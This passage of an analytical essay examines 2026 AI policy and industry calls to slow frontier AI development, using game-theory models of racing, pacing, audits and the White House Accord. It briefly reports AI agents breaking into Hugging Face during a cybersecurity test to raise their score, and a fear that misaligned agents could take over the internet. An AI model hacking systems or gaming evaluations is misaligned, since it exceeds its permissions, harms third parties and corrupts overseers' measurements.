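A review that delays every developer by a month doesn't change their relative positions in the race, whereas an order against one company sends its customers to competitors. Outsiders can't tell how evenly the government treats developers, because it hasn't published the terms of the review. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish them. A company can still use a model for its own research while the release is delayed.

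State laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to have safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2 percent of any covered developer's annual revenue, so the penalty alone won't slow a race. The laws could still help sustain restraint by making accidents visible to rivals and the public.

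### Calls for a common slowdown

Six months after Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos that they would prefer a pause if everyone joined, many of their employees asked for something similar in an open letter. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which includes a copy of the signatures, lists 1,134 people as of July 28, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The other 18 came from elsewhere. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

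The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, and they disagreed about how much restraint they wanted. In statements quoted by thezvi, Dean Ball of OpenAI said that he and most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown that would still leave progress much faster than it already was, and Drake Thomas of Anthropic put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40 percent.

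OpenAI was dealing with a serious accident at the time. During a cybersecurity test, its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a higher score. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, and later that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as expecting voluntary slowdowns to become common until the companies have shared safety standards.

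In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face breach showed what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that such a group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could not learn much about alignment from the weak models of the time, but that an extra year or two would now be very valuable.

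His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult.
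3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

*Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Altman and Musk backed the call the same day. Hassabis soon backed it too. A few days before the call, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

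Employees may have more influence over these companies than customers do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. If he is right, competition for researchers encourages some safety practices, and more employers would strengthen this effect by giving researchers more choice. But researchers also like working on the best models, so competition for them also encourages speed.

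The November essay proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower frontier overall. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on better models. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has also delayed training its next model.

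Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait wholly inadequate. He compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He supposes that six more model generations remain before AI becomes extremely powerful, which would make the total wait 84 days. On Gan's figures, if all three developers waited that long, the chance of disaster would fall from 75 to about 69 percent. If only one waited and the others carried on as before, it would fall to about 73 percent. Even this overstates the benefit, because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the previous model during the 14 days.

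### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They promised four things:

- internal controls that monitor what their models can do and how well aligned they are
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
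- an independent board committee that oversees the results

On December 3, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

The Accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord sets no penalties, doesn't require companies to publish the audit results and doesn't address speed. Its text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

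Gan treats the audits as a way to raise safety effort and asks how developers would respond. The table shows the chance of disaster with three developers. The column for research held at 50 percent follows from Gan's formulas.

| Compute for safety | Compute for research in a race | Risk if research stayed at 50% | Risk in a race | Risk under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
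| 10% | 59% | 65.1% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 46.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

In this model, more safety work leaves less danger for a delay to remove, so each developer has less reason to wait. At 25 percent, the faster race cancels about a quarter of the benefit. If audits instead made existing safety research more productive, the faster race would cancel 26 to 34 percent of the gain. Safety effort still reduces the risk, but each developer gains as much as before from speeding up.

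The 54 percent figure is probably too favourable to the Accord, which doesn't require any particular share of compute for safety, let alone five times the share Gan assumes is used today. But the model also can't represent an audit that catches a specific mistake. A competent auditor might have prevented the 2026 break-ins during cybersecurity tests without changing anyone's speed.

The audits could also help with pacing if the auditors reported how fast each company was moving, because pacing depends on knowing what rivals are doing. The Accord already commits the companies to meet regularly and set safety standards. Gan notes that even these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and an agreement on speed would probably raise more. In a post that thezvi reprints, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond proposes using the Defense Production Act to give the companies a narrow antitrust exemption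 so they can agree on delays and enforce them.

### Three readings

The companies may be in an assurance game, in which they would stop together if each could trust the rest. Hammond disagrees, writing that the companies closest to automating AI research "feel locked into a prisoners dilemma", mainly with one another. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom thezvi also quotes, doesn't think they are in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks the danger is now so great that nobody should be doing capability research at a frontier lab, and that if one lab stopped, others would find it easier to follow. His view goes further than an assurance game because it makes stopping the best choice even for a company whose rivals carry on.

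Executives' statements are weak evidence for the assurance reading. In the assurance game from the first section, a developer that plans to be hasty scores 2.5 if its rival is careful and 2 if its rival is hasty. Like an honest developer, it therefore wants its rival to be careful and would make the same promises. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this problem in 1990.

Anthropic's embedded evaluators are better evidence, because a company that planned to speed up in secret would have little reason to let them in. But the evaluators can reassure a rival only if they are allowed to tell it promptly whether Anthropic has kept to a slower pace.

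An assurance game also has to include every developer near the frontier. Amodei wants an extra year or two, but Epoch AI estimates that Chinese developers have been only about seven months behind on average. If the American companies slowed down alone, they could delay the arrival of any given capability by about seven months. The delay might be longer if Chinese developers rely on American models for some of their progress.

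A second reading is that the calls for pacing are cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker can make without giving anything up. Anthropic released its 5.2 models on November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's new model scored above the earlier trend. But both companies had presumably begun work on these models before Amodei's September essay, so a real slowdown might not show in releases until 2027.

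The 14-day wait is weak evidence against the charge of cheap talk. In Gan's model, a developer in a race chooses the speed that best balances its chance of winning the prize against the added danger. If it then goes slightly slower, the reduced danger nearly makes up for the lower chance of winning, so a small delay leaves it almost no worse off. Only a large delay would show that a company was making a sacrifice.

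The third reading is that the companies in front want to protect their position. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing everyone down. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the leader has to let its follower catch up before both keep to the safe pace.

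Other facts fit this reading less well. Musk backed the proposal although xAI was well behind and freezing the ranking would have kept it there. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it became law, and the act's heaviest duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million, whereas a company trying to keep newcomers out would want the heaviest duties to fall on smaller companies. But the law mostly required things that Anthropic already did, so it burdened some rivals more than Anthropic.

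According to The AI Daily Brief, critics of the employees' letter also complained that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. Continuing that work is weak evidence of insincerity, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want a common rule and still race without one.

Companies' responses to particular events would be more informative:

| Event | In an assurance game | If the calls are cheap talk | If the leader is protecting its position |
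|---|---|---|---|
| A rival proves that it has slowed down | It slows down too | It carries on | It carries on and extends its lead |
| Congress drafts a speed limit with inspections | It supports the bill if all close rivals have to comply | It praises the aim and works to weaken the bill | It supports the bill if the ranking stays the same |
| A follower wants to catch up before everyone slows down | It agrees if its lead is small | It makes no firm offer | It refuses |
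| A rule exempts small developers far behind the frontier | It accepts the exemption | It has no strong view | It objects |

OpenAI's pause in July was the closest thing so far to the first of these events. In August Senator Bernie Sanders complained in a letter to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta that their companies were "still racing ahead". But OpenAI's rivals had no proof of the pause and did not know how long it would last, so even a company willing to join a lasting slowdown had little reason to stop.
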